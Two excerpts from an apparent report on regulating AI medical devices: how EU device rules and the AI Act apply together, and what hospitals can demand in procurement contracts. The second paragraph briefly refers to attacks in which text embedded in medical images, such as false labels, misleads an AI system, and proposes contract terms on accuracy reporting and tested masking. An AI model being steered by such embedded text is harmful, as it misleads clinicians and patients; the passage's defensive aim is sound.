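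Europe's medical device rules apply alongside the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance on applying the two together, states that most AI devices that need approval from an outside assessment body count as high-risk. Manufacturers may use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws if they meet all the requirements of both. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and guidelines on avoiding duplicate work are due by 1 August 2027. A December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

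Article 15 and the FDA's guidance mainly address manufacturers, so a hospital that wants protection against embedded text has to ask for it when buying a system. The contract could require the manufacturer to report the system's accuracy on images with false labels, give notice before changing the model, and state which kinds of masking it has tested.
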